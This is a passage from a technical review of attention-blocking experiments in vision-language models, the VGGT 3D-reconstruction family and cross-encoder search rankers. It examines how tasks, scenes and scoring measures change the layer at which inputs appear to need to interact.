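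In the first row, blocking lowered accuracy by 17.4 points overall, but by only 3.1 points on the roughly half of items that stayed in the normal range. Accuracy on the other half must have fallen by about 32 points. If Qwen3-VL-8B normally did equally well on both halves, its accuracy on those items fell from about 41% to about 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had lost only the comparison should have fallen to the guessing rate, so this would suggest that blocking disrupted more than the comparison.

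A less alarming explanation is that these heads may have given the first image little weight to begin with on the items that stayed in range, so the block removed little. Deciding between the two explanations would require comparing the effects of spreading and shuffling on exactly the items that stayed in range under the block, but Zhang reports each operation only on the items that stayed in range under that operation.

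Whichever is right, the block alone doesn't establish that these heads carry the comparison in Qwen3-VL-8B. Spreading and shuffling give much stronger evidence. They left about 95% of the exact-copy items in the normal range, yet accuracy on those items still fell by 18 to 19 points, to chance. A probe on the answer position, which had identified the correct candidate in 62.2% of these items, also fell to chance when the attention was spread evenly. Applying either operation to the control sets with matched attention lowered accuracy on this task by less than one point, so disturbing just any heads that read the other image isn't enough to cause the drop.

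Checking only length can miss abnormal hidden states, because a state of ordinary length can still point in a direction that never occurs in a normal run. On the same-scene task, every operation also missed the target Zhang had set in advance of at most 5% of items outside the range. Leaving out the out-of-range items hardly changed the losses on that task.

#### What spreading and shuffling can miss

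Operations that preserve attention mass also have side effects. On the same-scene task, spreading lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 32.2 points, while removing the attention lowered it by only 21.2, so giving the second image an average of the first was worse than giving it nothing. In the notation above, spreading removes $\bar v_A$ but also adds $u_A$, which probably causes the extra 11-point drop.

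Both operations also let some information through, because the total weight a candidate gives to the first image still depends on how well that image's keys fit the candidate's queries, as in the MiniLM leak. If a model used this total as a sign of a match, neither operation would reveal it.

A large loss from spreading attention evenly doesn't prove that a model's attention depends on content. $\pi_{0.5}$ plans a robot's actions 50 steps at a time, with one token per step. When Zheng and colleagues spread the attention among these tokens evenly on three tasks, the robot succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts instead of 58. When they instead used a fixed attention pattern that came from other tasks and depended only on the distance between steps, it succeeded in 64. On these three tasks, the model needed attention based on position, not content, although the fixed pattern lowered success on two others.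 In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), by contrast, replacing every attention pattern with its average had the same effect as making it uniform, so the average pattern gave those models no benefit over uniform attention.

Attention based only on position can't explain Zhang's result for exact copies, because the shapes move between the images. The attention maps also show that attention depends on content. In one example, 53% of the correct candidate's attention to the first image went to the marked shape. For a wrong candidate, 6% went to the marked shape and 55% to the wrong candidate's own copy.

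In the photographs, the marker mattered more. Even wrong candidates attended mostly to the marked reference, which was the only marked place in the first image. When Zhang drew identical markers at the places that corresponded to the wrong candidates, their attention moved there, and in some cases the answer changed accordingly. So the heads seem to select conspicuous places first and then weight them by similarity. Spreading and shuffling destroy both kinds of selection, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from each.

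### Semantic matches bypass these heads

Disrupting the heads had much less effect on semantic items than on exact copies. Disrupting 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its accuracy by at most 3.6 points, and disrupting 16 in InternVL3.5-8B had no measurable effect. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B answered 46.6% of the semantic items correctly, well above guessing, so it must get these answers some other way. The effect may be small partly because Zhang chose the heads by their behaviour on exact copies. Someone who ran the same block only on semantic items might have concluded that the second image's tokens hardly need to attend to the first image, while running it on exact copies with the same model would lead to the opposite conclusion.

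Zhang tested whether the heads could learn semantic matching by freezing the models and training small additions to these heads' query and key matrices, about 0.02% of all parameters, on 2,000 semantic items. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 35.4% to 60.5% in InternVL3.5-8B. Training random heads in the same layers gave 67.7% and 58.4%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on which heads are trained. The advantage of the chosen heads is real but small, at 3.6 and 2.1 points.

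A better test starts from a model whose training was free to change the attention matrices in every layer. Such training raised accuracy by 34.8 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 37.0 in InternVL3.5-8B. Zhang then moved attention weights between the original and the trained model while both processed the same item, touching only the chosen heads and only the rows in which tokens of the second image do the reading:

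- **Transplant** puts the trained model's weights into the original model. Over three training runs, this recovered 35% to 51% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B. Random sets of heads recovered at most 7%.
- **Restore** puts the original weights back into the trained model. This removed only 13% to 17% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2% to 5% in InternVL3.5-8B.

The transplant avoids most of the problems described so far because it removes no attention and inserts a pattern that a working model produced. With the transplant, only 1% to 5% of items fell outside the normal range, compared with 2% in the unmodified model. The transplant shows that the attention of these heads is enough to produce a good part of the improvement. The restore test shows that the trained model can do without most of that attention, which implies that it has backup routes.

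Zhang also tested whether the new attention pattern came from the heads' own matrices or from the hidden states they received. Applying the original matrices to the trained model's hidden states reproduced 83% of the transplant's effect in Qwen3-VL-8B and 86% in InternVL3.5-8B, so training had mostly changed the hidden states reaching these heads. Even when a comparison is observed to depend on certain heads, it may succeed or fail because of how earlier layers encoded the items being compared.

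The choice of reading positions also mattered. In the models where only the chosen heads were trained, restoring the second image's rows removed 35% to 42% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 5% in InternVL3.5-8B. Restoring the same heads at every position removed 75% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 37% in InternVL3.5-8B. Much of what these heads learned therefore took effect at later positions, such as the question and the answer, which a block on B←A does not cover.

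### Comparison spread over 24 layers

The chosen heads in Qwen3-VL-8B are spread from layer 1 to layer 24, so it is doubtful that this model has a single layer where comparison starts. Extending a prefix block through the layers would block these heads a few at a time. If their contributions were additive, accuracy would fall gradually, and the latest sufficient start would mainly depend on the smallest loss the test set can detect. If later heads could compensate for earlier ones, accuracy would stay level for many layers and drop only when too few heads remained, well after the comparison had begun.

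Some evidence supports substitution, though it comes from the models trained on semantic items. Three times, Zhang switched off the trained additions on a random half of the chosen heads. If the heads contributed independently, this should have removed about half the gain, which is 14 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and about 12.5 in InternVL3.5-8B. It removed only 5.8 to 9.4 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 4.2 to 6.1 in InternVL3.5-8B.

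Finding one of the heads in layer 1 doesn't show that comparison starts there, either. Zhang disrupted all 32 heads together, so the loss can't be attributed to any one of them. Heads qualified by attending to the matching region, and a head in the first layer could do that with exact copies simply because identical patches have similar vectors. Testing whether the early heads matter would take a series of spreading or shuffling experiments that add the heads layer by layer, once from the bottom up and once from the top down.

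## How the choice of measure moves the apparent starting layer

Even a clean block can leave the score unchanged if the score doesn't measure what the model lost. Researchers blocked attention in the same nine layers of a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from several photographs, using the same weights each time, and the score fell by anywhere from nothing to more than half, depending on the measure.

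### A prefix block on a frozen 3D model

VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer), released in 2025, takes a set of photographs of a scene and predicts where each camera stood and how far away each visible surface is. An image encoder turns each photograph, or frame, into patch tokens. The model adds one camera token and four register tokens per frame, which collect information about the whole image. The tokens then pass through 48 transformer layers that alternate between frame layers, where tokens attend only to tokens from their own image, and global layers, where they can attend to tokens from every image. Images can affect one another only in the 24 global layers, numbered 0 to 23.

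To save computation, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AVGGT*, turned global layers 0 to 8 into frame layers by keeping the trained weights but running attention on each image separately. This is a prefix block between all the images at once. It is unusually complete because the camera and register tokens also stay within their own image, so no token can relay information between images. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a paper on VGGT's successor, notes that the tokens carry no image index except for a marker for the reference frame, so they don't reveal the other images' places in the sequence either.

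Sun and colleagues argue that the early global layers form no meaningful correspondences, which are links between patches that show the same point in different photographs. In layer 1, the strongest attention links join patches at the same height in the image, whatever the patches show. In layer 5, many links lead to a small, fixed set of patches. The strongest links join a patch to itself or to the same spot seen from another camera only in the middle layers, such as layer 12. In the supplement to the conference version, *AVGGT* (2026), the researchers also turned every photograph upside down, which leaves the scene unchanged. The most attended patches changed almost entirely in layer 4 but mostly stayed on the same spots in the scene in layer 11.

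On RealEstate10K (RE10K), a collection of video clips, the block only slightly lowered a score for camera position called AUC@5, from 63.18 to 62.83. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early global layers are not essential for relating the views.

Similar attention patterns appear in StreamVGGT, a version of VGGT for video in which each frame can attend only to itself and earlier frames. *Linear-time Online Visual Geometry Transformer with Hybrid Architecture* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first and last layers, a new frame spreads its attention almost evenly over past tokens, while in layer 14, a fifth of those tokens receive 90% of that attention.

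A head that attends equally to everything still passes information between the images, because it copies an average of them all into each token. That average can't be used to match a table corner in one photograph to the same corner in another, but it does carry information about the set as a whole. The attention maps are therefore good evidence that detailed matching starts late, but much weaker evidence that nothing useful passes between the images before then.

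### Strict and lenient scores

The pose score compares the cameras in pairs. For each pair of photographs, let $e$ be the error in degrees of the predicted rotation between the cameras or of the predicted direction from one to the other, whichever is larger. Mahdi, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Matched Sparse Attention for Low-Redundancy 3D Reconstruction*, define the score as an average over whole-degree thresholds,

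$$\text{AUC@}k=\frac{100}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}P(e<t),$$

where $P(e<t)$ is the share of pairs with an error below $t$ degrees. Suppose the error of one pair grows from 0.5° to 1.5°. Its contribution to AUC@3 falls from 100 to 67, but its contribution to AUC@30 only from 100 to 97. If the error grows from 5° to 12°, AUC@3 doesn't change, since the pair already counted for nothing, while the contribution to AUC@30 falls by 23 points.

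Sung, Kim and Lim (2026), in *GPA-VGGT*, scored accelerated versions of VGGT both ways, with ten images per scene. They used RE10K, whose neighbouring views overlap heavily, and CO3D, which has more widely spaced views of detailed objects. AVGGT(2) is the version of Sun and colleagues' method that also drops half the patches from the keys and values in the later global layers. Its scores therefore reflect both the early block and the later thinning, so the last row gives the early block alone. Sung and colleagues report only the strict score for that row.

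| Model | CO3D, AUC@3 | CO3D, AUC@30 | RE10K, AUC@3 | RE10K, AUC@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 57.49 | 91.71 | 44.78 | 85.76 |
| AVGGT(2) | 51.87 | 90.65 | 44.68 | 85.70 |
| Early block only | 54.43 | – | 44.45 | – |

On CO3D, AVGGT(2) loses 5.6 points on the strict score and about one on the lenient score. Sung and colleagues attribute its weakness there to how it thins the later layers. Their ablation suggests that the thinning explains at most part of the loss, because the early block alone lowers the score by 3.1 points, over half of the total (though separate losses need not add up). On RE10K, where Sun and colleagues ran their test of the early layers, no version loses more than 0.4 points. Differences that small are hard to interpret, and a variant that reopened a little of the early exchange scored 45.20, above the intact model.

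Sung and colleagues also applied the early block to two related models and reported the results at four thresholds. In $\pi^3$, they blocked the first ten of 18 global layers. The table shows the points lost.

| Model and images | AUC@3 | AUC@5 | AUC@10 | AUC@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi^3$, CO3D | 1.76 | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| $\pi^3$, RE10K | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| VGGT-Ω, CO3D | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
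| VGGT-Ω, RE10K | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

If we tolerate a loss of one point on CO3D, we can block attention between images in the first ten global layers of $\pi^3$ when we measure by AUC@10 or AUC@30, but not when we measure by AUC@3 or AUC@5. The latest sufficient start therefore depends on the measure, even for the same model.

AUC@3 mostly magnifies small errors, so its larger drop does not by itself show that the strict score detects harm the lenient one misses. By the formula above, a loss of $x$ points in AUC@$k$ means that the average error, rounded down to whole degrees and capped at $k$, has grown by $kx/100$ degrees. If Sung and colleagues' scores use the same thresholds, the block on $\pi^3$ added about 0.05° to the error capped at 3° and about 0.12° to the error capped at 30°. With a tolerance of 0.1° instead of one point, the block would then pass on the strict measure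 and fail on the lenient one, reversing the earlier verdicts. Whether small errors should be magnified depends on what the reconstruction is for.

The smaller losses in VGGT-Ω don't show that it can do without early exchange between images, because the prefix block was incomplete. A quarter of the model's global layers use register attention, in which only the registers of all the images attend to one another. Each image's patches then get the shared information from their own registers in the next frame layer. Sung and colleagues left the register layers at positions 2 and 6 open, so the images could still exchange information there.

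### Coarse exchange before detailed matching

The early layers of VGGT could affect the camera score even if they don't match patches. Sung and colleagues measured how far blocking attention between images in these layers shifted the output of global layer 8. The shift was 15.5% of the outputs' overall spread, and its direction differed from image to image, with an average cosine similarity of −0.09 between the shifts of two images. A common shift would have preserved the relations between images that the camera score depends on, but unrelated shifts disturb them.

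They then let each image attend to a small shared set of tokens, made up of every image's camera and register tokens plus a few averages over groups of similar patches. The displacement fell to 7.8%, and AUC@3 on CO3D recovered from 54.43 to 57.25, close to the intact model's score. Since the averages blur out individual patches, the early layers probably need only a rough summary of the other views. Detailed matching can happen later, in the middle layers, where *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) also finds that the strongest links resemble geometric matches.

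Mahdi and colleagues' results support this. They limited early exchange in VGGT to the camera and register tokens and 256 patches, sampled at random but favoring those that receive the most attention. Every token reads the same 256 patches, so the early layers can't match particular points. They restricted most of the later layers in the same way but left layers 11 to 16 intact. On 13 test scenes with little overlap between views, the model lost only 1.4 points of AUC@5.

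Of the stages of interaction described earlier, *use* seems to begin in VGGT's early global layers and *relation* in the middle ones. Sun and colleagues may therefore be right about correspondences but wrong that the early layers hardly matter.

However, the early block has a side effect that could account for some of its damage. With ten images and nearly even attention, about 90% of a token's attention goes to other images, so blocking it multiplies the weights within the token's own image by about ten. Mahdi and colleagues' results show how sensitive VGGT is to such shifts. They correct each sampled patch so that it counts for all the patches it represents. Without the correction, the loss on the same 13 scenes rose from 1.4 points to 36, even though the same patches were available.

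Sung and colleagues' shared averages include a similar correction, so they restore both information about the other images and some of the lost attention weight. An experimenter could separate these effects by supplying averages from an unrelated scene. If the score recovered just as well, the early layers would need something to attend to rather than information about the other views.

### Other scenes, other tasks

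Mahdi and colleagues also ran the plain early block on VGGT, with all the other layers intact. They used five scenes and averaged over five selections of images from each, usually with 32 images per selection. The middle column shows the average number of images in which a given point is visible.

| Scene | Images per point | AUC@5 lost |
|---|---|---|
| TUM fr1_room | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| ETH3D office | 5.5 | 1.5 |
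| ETH3D courtyard | 7.7 | 33.1 |
| 7-Scenes office | 13.0 | −1.1 |
| TUM fr3_long_office | 15.4 | 0.5 |

Every row uses the same weights, cutoff and measure. A researcher who tested only the last two scenes would conclude that the images don't need to interact before layer 9, but the courtyard result contradicts that. Heavy overlap between views may give later layers enough information to make up for the missing exchange. Overlap can't fully explain the difference between scenes, though, because scene points in the ETH3D office appear in fewer images than those in the courtyard, and the office loses only 1.5 points.

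Measuring a different task can reverse the result. On the 13 test scenes, a version of AVGGT that keeps a quarter of the patches as keys in the later layers lowered AUC@5 from 57.4 to 47.1. But on the subset with depth data, the average relative depth error improved from 4.34% to 4.08%. The depth score rescales each image separately before measuring the error, so how well the images fit together hardly affects it.

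The choice of measure also changes where the exchange between images appears to end. *RegimeVGGT* (You, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that skipping global attention in the last six layers preserved the reconstructed surfaces but ruined the camera positions. The exchange therefore looks complete after 18 global layers when measured by the surfaces, but not when measured by the camera positions. VGGT predicts surfaces from the patch tokens and cameras from the camera tokens, and the patch tokens may already contain the information they need while the camera tokens are still receiving it.

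When Sun and colleagues turned the last four global layers of AVGGT(2) into frame layers, camera pose accuracy dropped much less, with AUC@5 falling from 61.96 to 59.64. They changed fewer layers and tested on RE10K, where even large changes to a model seem to lower scores only slightly.

### How to state a latest sufficient start

"The largest cutoff that causes no measurable loss" is therefore incomplete until it names the task, the inputs, the measure and the largest loss that counts as none. Let $m$ be the measure, $\delta$ the tolerance, and $D_m(c)$ the average loss when the block covers layers 1 to $c$. The latest sufficient start is then

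$$c^*(m,\delta)=\max\{\,c:\ U_m(c')\le\delta\ \text{ for every } c'\le c\,\},$$

where $U_m(c')$ is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $D_m(c')$. Requiring every smaller cutoff to pass as well prevents one lucky result at a deep cutoff from deciding the matter.

Under the rule above, a small test set makes it harder to declare a block harmless. If we instead used the largest cutoff at which the loss is not statistically significant, a small test set would push the apparent start later, because losses would be harder to detect.

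Mahdi and colleagues' evaluation is a good model for the statistics, although their method reduces attention rather than blocking it up to a cutoff layer. They compared each altered run with an intact run on the same images. Before testing, they set tolerances of 3 points of AUC@5 for the average loss and 5 points for its upper confidence limit. The average loss was 1.38 points, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.01.

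Mahdi and colleagues computed the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws scenes at random with replacement, then image selections within each scene, and recomputes the average loss 10,000 times. Drawing whole scenes matters because several selections from one courtyard are not independent evidence about courtyards in general. Intact and altered runs should also share a software setup, because the intact model's AUC@5 differed by up to about one point between the two setups they used, which is more than the drop caused by the early block on RE10K.

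The average loss across the five scenes in the table above is 7.9 points, or 1.6 without the courtyard. Resampling the five scene averages gives a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 21 points. Five scenes are too few for the limits to be reliable, but the interval is so wide that, with a tolerance of 3 points, these data cannot support the claim that attention between VGGT's images can be blocked through layer 8.

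Interpreting a loss also requires a floor to compare it with. In a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 50%, a fall from 90% to 86% removes a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing. For camera pose, the chance score is close to zero, because a random rotation and a random direction would both be within 30° of the truth at most about once in 1,000 attempts. A more useful floor is the score under a full block, which cuts attention between the images in every global layer.

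For the made-up six-layer model that judged whether two pictures show the same shape, a full statement might read as follows. On 2,000 test pairs, the intact model scores 90%, and guessing and blocking every layer both give 50%. Blocking attention in both directions in layers 1 to 3 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points (95% interval −0.5 to 1.3), and smaller cutoffs lower it by no more than that. Blocking layers 1 to 4 lowers it by 40 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, chosen in advance, the latest sufficient start for accuracy on these pairs is layer 3.

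## Training a model with the inputs kept apart in its lower layers

A retrained mask restricts attention during training. Because the model can adapt to the mask, it usually scores much better than a model given the same mask only after training, as the fine-tuned version of Li's web-page model did. A model trained without the mask may still start comparing its inputs in much earlier layers.

### One mask, before and after training

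Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, tested the same mask with and without fine-tuning. They gave an 8-billion-parameter language model several retrieved passages followed by a question. In every layer, each passage could attend only to itself, while the question could attend to all the passages. With the weights unchanged, the mask lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 66.1% to 49.9%. After fine-tuning with the mask, accuracy was 70.0%.

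The final figure is higher than the original because fine-tuning also trained the model on the task. An ordinary model fine-tuned on the same data with full attention averaged 71.3%. The mask therefore lowers the average by about 16 points in the frozen model and about one point after retraining.

Ma and colleagues trained on every example twice, once with the mask and once without. The same trained model scored 70.0% with the mask and 71.8% without it. A good score with the mask therefore does not show whether information moves between the passages when the mask is off.

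Retraining doesn't always restore the lost performance, though. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) reports that Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned model does very badly at identifying the paragraph an abstract came from.

### How late two texts can meet

In *DeFormer*, Cao, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) processed a question and a passage separately in the first nine layers of BERT-base and together in the last three. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 88.5 to 87.1. They reached 87.1 by adding two training objectives that pushed the split model's predictions and upper-layer states towards those of an ordinary BERT. Without these objectives, the split model scored 85.8, so nearly half of that 2.7-point loss was due to the training method rather than to separating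 the inputs. The latest layer at which a retrained model can start comparing the inputs and still perform well therefore depends on how well it was trained.

Without the extra objectives, the loss was negligible for splits up to layer 3 in BERT-base and up to layer 13 in the 24-layer BERT-large. For later splits, it grew slowly at first, then steeply in the last few layers.

Cao and colleagues also examined an ordinary BERT. They paired each of 100 passages with five questions and found that the passage's hidden states varied less with the question in the lower layers than in the upper ones. In *miniReranker*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly varied the first input to a ranker based on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The second input's states stayed almost identical in the shallow layers and diverged sharply in the middle ones. They then trained rankers that allowed attention between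 the inputs only in layers 8 to 16 of the smallest model and layers 8 to 21 of the larger two. The full method, which also skips the top layers and discards some image tokens, kept about 96% of the unrestricted ranker's performance.

These measurements provide evidence about ordinary models, which retraining a model with a mask cannot do on its own. But they measure how much one input's states depend on the other input, not whether later layers use that dependence, and even a small change in the states may be enough to affect a later layer. Cao and colleagues also compared the split BERT with the ordinary one layer by layer. The states were similar in the lower layers but differed significantly in the upper ones, so the split model probably reaches its answers in a somewhat different way.

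#### Relevant or highly relevant

MacAvaney, Nardini and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to search in *Efficient Document Re-Ranking for Transformers by Precomputing Term Representations*, calling their method PreTTR. They trained a BERT-base ranker for every cutoff from 1 to 11, with [CLS] on the query's side of the mask. P@20 is the share of the top 20 documents that are relevant at all. ERR@20 and nDCG@20 also reward a ranker for putting the most relevant documents first. An asterisk marks a significant loss.

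| Separate layers | Web, P@20 | Web, ERR@20 | News, P@20 | News, nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.346 | 0.277 | 0.378 | 0.436 |
| 5 | 0.318 | 0.217 | 0.373 | 0.421 |
| 8 | 0.314 | 0.234 | 0.364 | 0.412* |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.230 | 0.358 | 0.404* |
| 11 | 0.338 | 0.194* | 0.253* | 0.259* |

On news, the graded score is significantly lower once the cutoff reaches 8, but P@20 doesn't drop significantly until 11. MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that a few joint layers are enough to recognise a relevant document but not to judge how relevant it is. The web results are weaker evidence because they rest on only 50 queries. At a cutoff of 5, ERR@20 is more than a fifth below the unmasked score, but the difference isn't significant.

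With 11 separate layers, the whole comparison takes place in [CLS], which has to carry the query into layer 12 and attend to document tokens computed without the query. This was good enough for P@20 on the web queries, which averaged 2.0 tokens, but failed on the news queries, which averaged 2.7. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that longer queries are harder to fit into one vector, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

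#### A different cutoff for each task

Milbauer and colleagues trained LAIT's 12-layer T5 encoder with every number of layers, from 0 to 12, that processed the inputs separately. On most tasks, scores changed little until 8 to 10 layers were separate. When the model rated how similar two sentences are, its correlation with human ratings was 90.3 with no separate layers, 89.4 with nine and 82.3 with ten. On MultiRC, whose questions draw on several sentences, the score fell earlier, from 78.1 with no separate layers to 75.6 with six and 71.4 with nine.

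A model can also keep its accuracy on the training task while losing accuracy on another. Milbauer and colleagues trained models to check claims against evidence on the FEVER dataset, then tested them without further training on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping the inputs apart in six layers lowered accuracy on FEVER only from 97.3% to 97.1%, but on MNLI it lowered accuracy from 47.9% to 35.2%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

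Models trained on VitaminC, which contains slightly different versions of the same evidence with different verdicts, lost only 1.6 points on MNLI. Perhaps a model can do well on FEVER by using clues in only one of the two texts. Comparing the texts less well would then barely lower its FEVER score, whereas a model trained on VitaminC has to learn to compare them better.

### Four masks in two search rankers

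For *MICE*, Vast and colleagues trained rankers from two small pretrained networks: MiniLM, which has 12 layers and is based on BERT, and Ettin-32M, which has 10 layers and follows ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT. They trained a new ranker for each of four masks, with five random seeds per mask, on MS MARCO web queries. Each mask includes the ones before it.

| Mask | What it adds | Layers |
|---|---|---|
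| 0 | The [SEP] tokens read neither text, nothing else reads [CLS], and each text may read only its own [SEP] | All |
| 1 | [CLS] may not read the document | All |
| 2 | The document may not read the query (D←Q) | All |
| 3 | The query may not read the document (Q←D) | 1 to the cutoff |

Under Mask 3, the document's states never depend on the query, and [CLS] can attend only to the query. The comparison must therefore happen in the query's tokens, after the cutoff. Vast and colleagues looked for the largest cutoff that preserved performance on familiar data, and chose layer 4 for MiniLM and layer 6 for Ettin.

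The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the seeds. "In-domain" covers MS MARCO and two TREC test sets, and "BEIR" covers 13 collections from other domains. BM25, which supplied the 1,000 candidates for each query, scores 42.5 in-domain and 43.0 on BEIR.

| Ranker | MiniLM, in-domain | MiniLM, BEIR | Ettin, in-domain | Ettin, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 63.8 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 48.3 |
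| Mask 0 | 63.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 47.8 |
| Mask 1 | 64.0 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Mask 2 | 63.0 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 46.7 |
| Mask 3 | 62.6 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 42.8 |

Mask 3 lowers MiniLM's in-domain score by 1.2 points and Ettin's by 1.1, so neither cutoff would pass with a tolerance of one point. Most of the drop comes from Mask 2, since blocking Q←D attention in the lower layers adds only 0.4 points for MiniLM and 0.2 for Ettin.

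These cutoffs apply only to the retrained rankers. Vast and colleagues also applied Masks 0 to 2, but not Mask 3, to finished rankers built from the same two networks, so there is no cutoff for frozen weights to compare with layers 4 and 6. Mask 0 lets the query and document attend to each other, but it still lowered the finished Ettin ranker's in-domain score from 61.9 to 23.4, while the ranker trained with Mask 0 lost 0.2 points.

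Vast and colleagues suspect that the mask disrupts Ettin's attention sinks, which may differ from those of BERT-like models. Mask 1 closes more routes than Mask 0, but the finished Ettin ranker scored 45.4 with Mask 1 and only 23.4 with Mask 0. So the drop in a frozen model's score can be a very poor guide to how much useful information a mask removes.

### Why one ranker gains outside its domain and the other loses

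On BEIR, Mask 3 raises MiniLM's score from 44.7 to 47.2 and lowers Ettin's from 48.3 to 42.8. Both rankers gain from Masks 0 and 1 and lose from Masks 2 and 3, but MiniLM gains more than it loses. Masks 0 and 1 together add 5.5 points for MiniLM and 0.4 for Ettin, and Masks 2 and 3 then remove 3.0 points from MiniLM and 5.9 from Ettin.

MiniLM had a lot of room to improve because its unmasked version was weak, scoring less than two points above BM25. The finished MiniLM ranker, which other developers trained with full attention, scores 49.5 on BEIR, so full attention alone doesn't explain the weakness. In a later set of runs, Vast and colleagues' unmasked MiniLM scored below BM25 on six of the 13 collections. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, it scored 49.1 and BM25 scored 67.9.

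They compared it with MICE, the faster ranker they designed from the mask results. The MiniLM version with four separate layers scored 69.2 on SciFact and averaged 5.7 points more than the unmasked ranker across BEIR. Nearly all of that gain came from the same six collections. The MICE version of ELECTRA, another BERT-like network, gained only about half a point over an unmasked ranker that already scored 51.0.

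Vast and colleagues suggest that the masks act as regularization, keeping the model from fitting quirks of its training data. In their view, [CLS] picks up misleading patterns when it can read the document directly. The rise from 46.3 to 50.2 under Mask 1 supports this.

However, the harm may come only from letting [CLS] attend to the document in the early layers. In MICE, [CLS] attends to the document after the layers that keep the two texts apart, and the model still does well on BEIR. The MICE paper's version of PreTTR, which keeps the texts apart for four layers and then allows all attention, also does well there (49.2).

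Ettin's larger loss has at least two possible causes. Vast and colleagues point out that they based the masks on studies of BERT-like rankers, and that ModernBERT may work differently. Ettin's cutoff is also deeper, which leaves it four layers to compare the inputs, while MiniLM has eight. Vast and colleagues chose both cutoffs by in-domain scores, which hardly changed. As with the models trained on FEVER, those scores may not have reflected a loss that appears only on unfamiliar data, and a cutoff chosen on BEIR might well be lower.

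### Dropping one direction

The ranker in *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders* stops the query from attending to the document (Q←D), the opposite of Mask 2, and lets [CLS] attend to both texts. Its nDCG@10 averaged 0.615 across four TREC passage sets, versus 0.619 with full attention. The researchers ran an equivalence test and found the two rankers equivalent to within 0.02.

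Vast and colleagues trained a 12-layer MiniLM with the same restriction between the texts. It scored 63.0 in-domain, the same as with Mask 2 and 0.8 below the unmasked ranker, so after retraining, either direction alone is nearly enough on in-domain data. By contrast, the already trained MiniLM ranker performed poorly without D←Q under the other masks.

Vast and colleagues prefer to keep Q←D, partly because Mask 2 scores 49.0 on BEIR while the ranker without Q←D scores 44.9. This comparison is biased against D←Q because Mask 2 includes Masks 0 and 1, which produced the gain. Dropping Q←D raises the BEIR score by 0.2 and dropping D←Q lowers it by 1.2, each compared with the same ranker before the change.

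Mask 1 also makes Q←D necessary by design, because [CLS] can't attend to the document and can only get information about it through the query's tokens. If Q←D were closed as well, every document would get the same score. A better reason to keep Q←D rather than D←Q is that a search engine can then store the document's states.

Retraining can also partly make up for lost context within a document. In the sparse-attention study, a ranker trained with document tokens that could not attend to one another averaged 0.572, about 8% below full attention. Blocking D←D in an already trained monoBERT lowered its score by about 17%, although the two experiments used different rankers and test sets.

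### Why scores fall beyond the cutoff

When Vast and colleagues moved MiniLM's cutoff past layer 4, its in-domain score fell. They suggest that too few joint layers may be left to judge relevance, or that the additional separate layers may damage the representations. For example, processing the texts separately in more layers might overwrite the identity of individual words with more general meaning, making exact matches harder to find.

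After its separate layers, MICE has a few interaction layers in which the query's tokens and [CLS] attend to fixed document states. It can also have a "lexical head", an extra attention head with preset weights that connects each query token to identical tokens in the document. The table gives in-domain scores for MiniLM.

| Separate layers | Interaction layers | Without lexical head | With lexical head |
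|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 62.5 | – |
| 8 | 3 | 61.1 | 62.4 |

After four separate layers, three interaction layers do as well as eight, so a shortage of interaction layers is unlikely to be the main problem. With the same number of interaction layers, eight separate layers do worse than four, and adding the lexical head recovers almost all of the difference. This supports the idea that separate encoding loses information about exact words, at least in MiniLM. An Ettin version with six separate and four interaction layers scores 61.4 with or without the head.

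But the two MiniLM versions with three interaction layers also build those layers from different parts of the pretrained network. One uses layers 5 to 7, and the other, which has eight separate layers, uses layers 9 to 11. The middle layers may simply be better at matching words. In the finished MiniLM ranker, the clearest exact-match heads were in layers 5 and 8 (counting from one), and the second version uses neither for interaction. In that case, the lexical head would still help by supplying matches that the later layers don't find, even if separate encoding had destroyed no information.

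An experiment could tell these explanations apart by varying the separate and joint layers independently. Researchers would train six versions of MiniLM, one for each combination of separate and joint layers. The separate layers would be either layers 1 to 4 or layers 1 to 8, and the joint layers would start as copies of layers 5 to 8, 9 to 12 or 5 to 12. Some versions would therefore use the same pretrained layers twice, first on each input separately and then on both together.

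| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too few joint layers | Eight joint layers beat either set of four |
| Harmful separate encoding | Four separate layers beat eight, whichever joint layers follow |
| Joint layers poorly suited to matching | Copies of layers 5 to 8 beat copies of layers 9 to 12 |

More than one of these results could occur. Some copied layers would also receive inputs from a depth they weren't trained on, so every version should train until its score stops improving. Otherwise, slow adaptation could look like damage from encoding the inputs separately.

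## Replacing one input's stream with activations from another run

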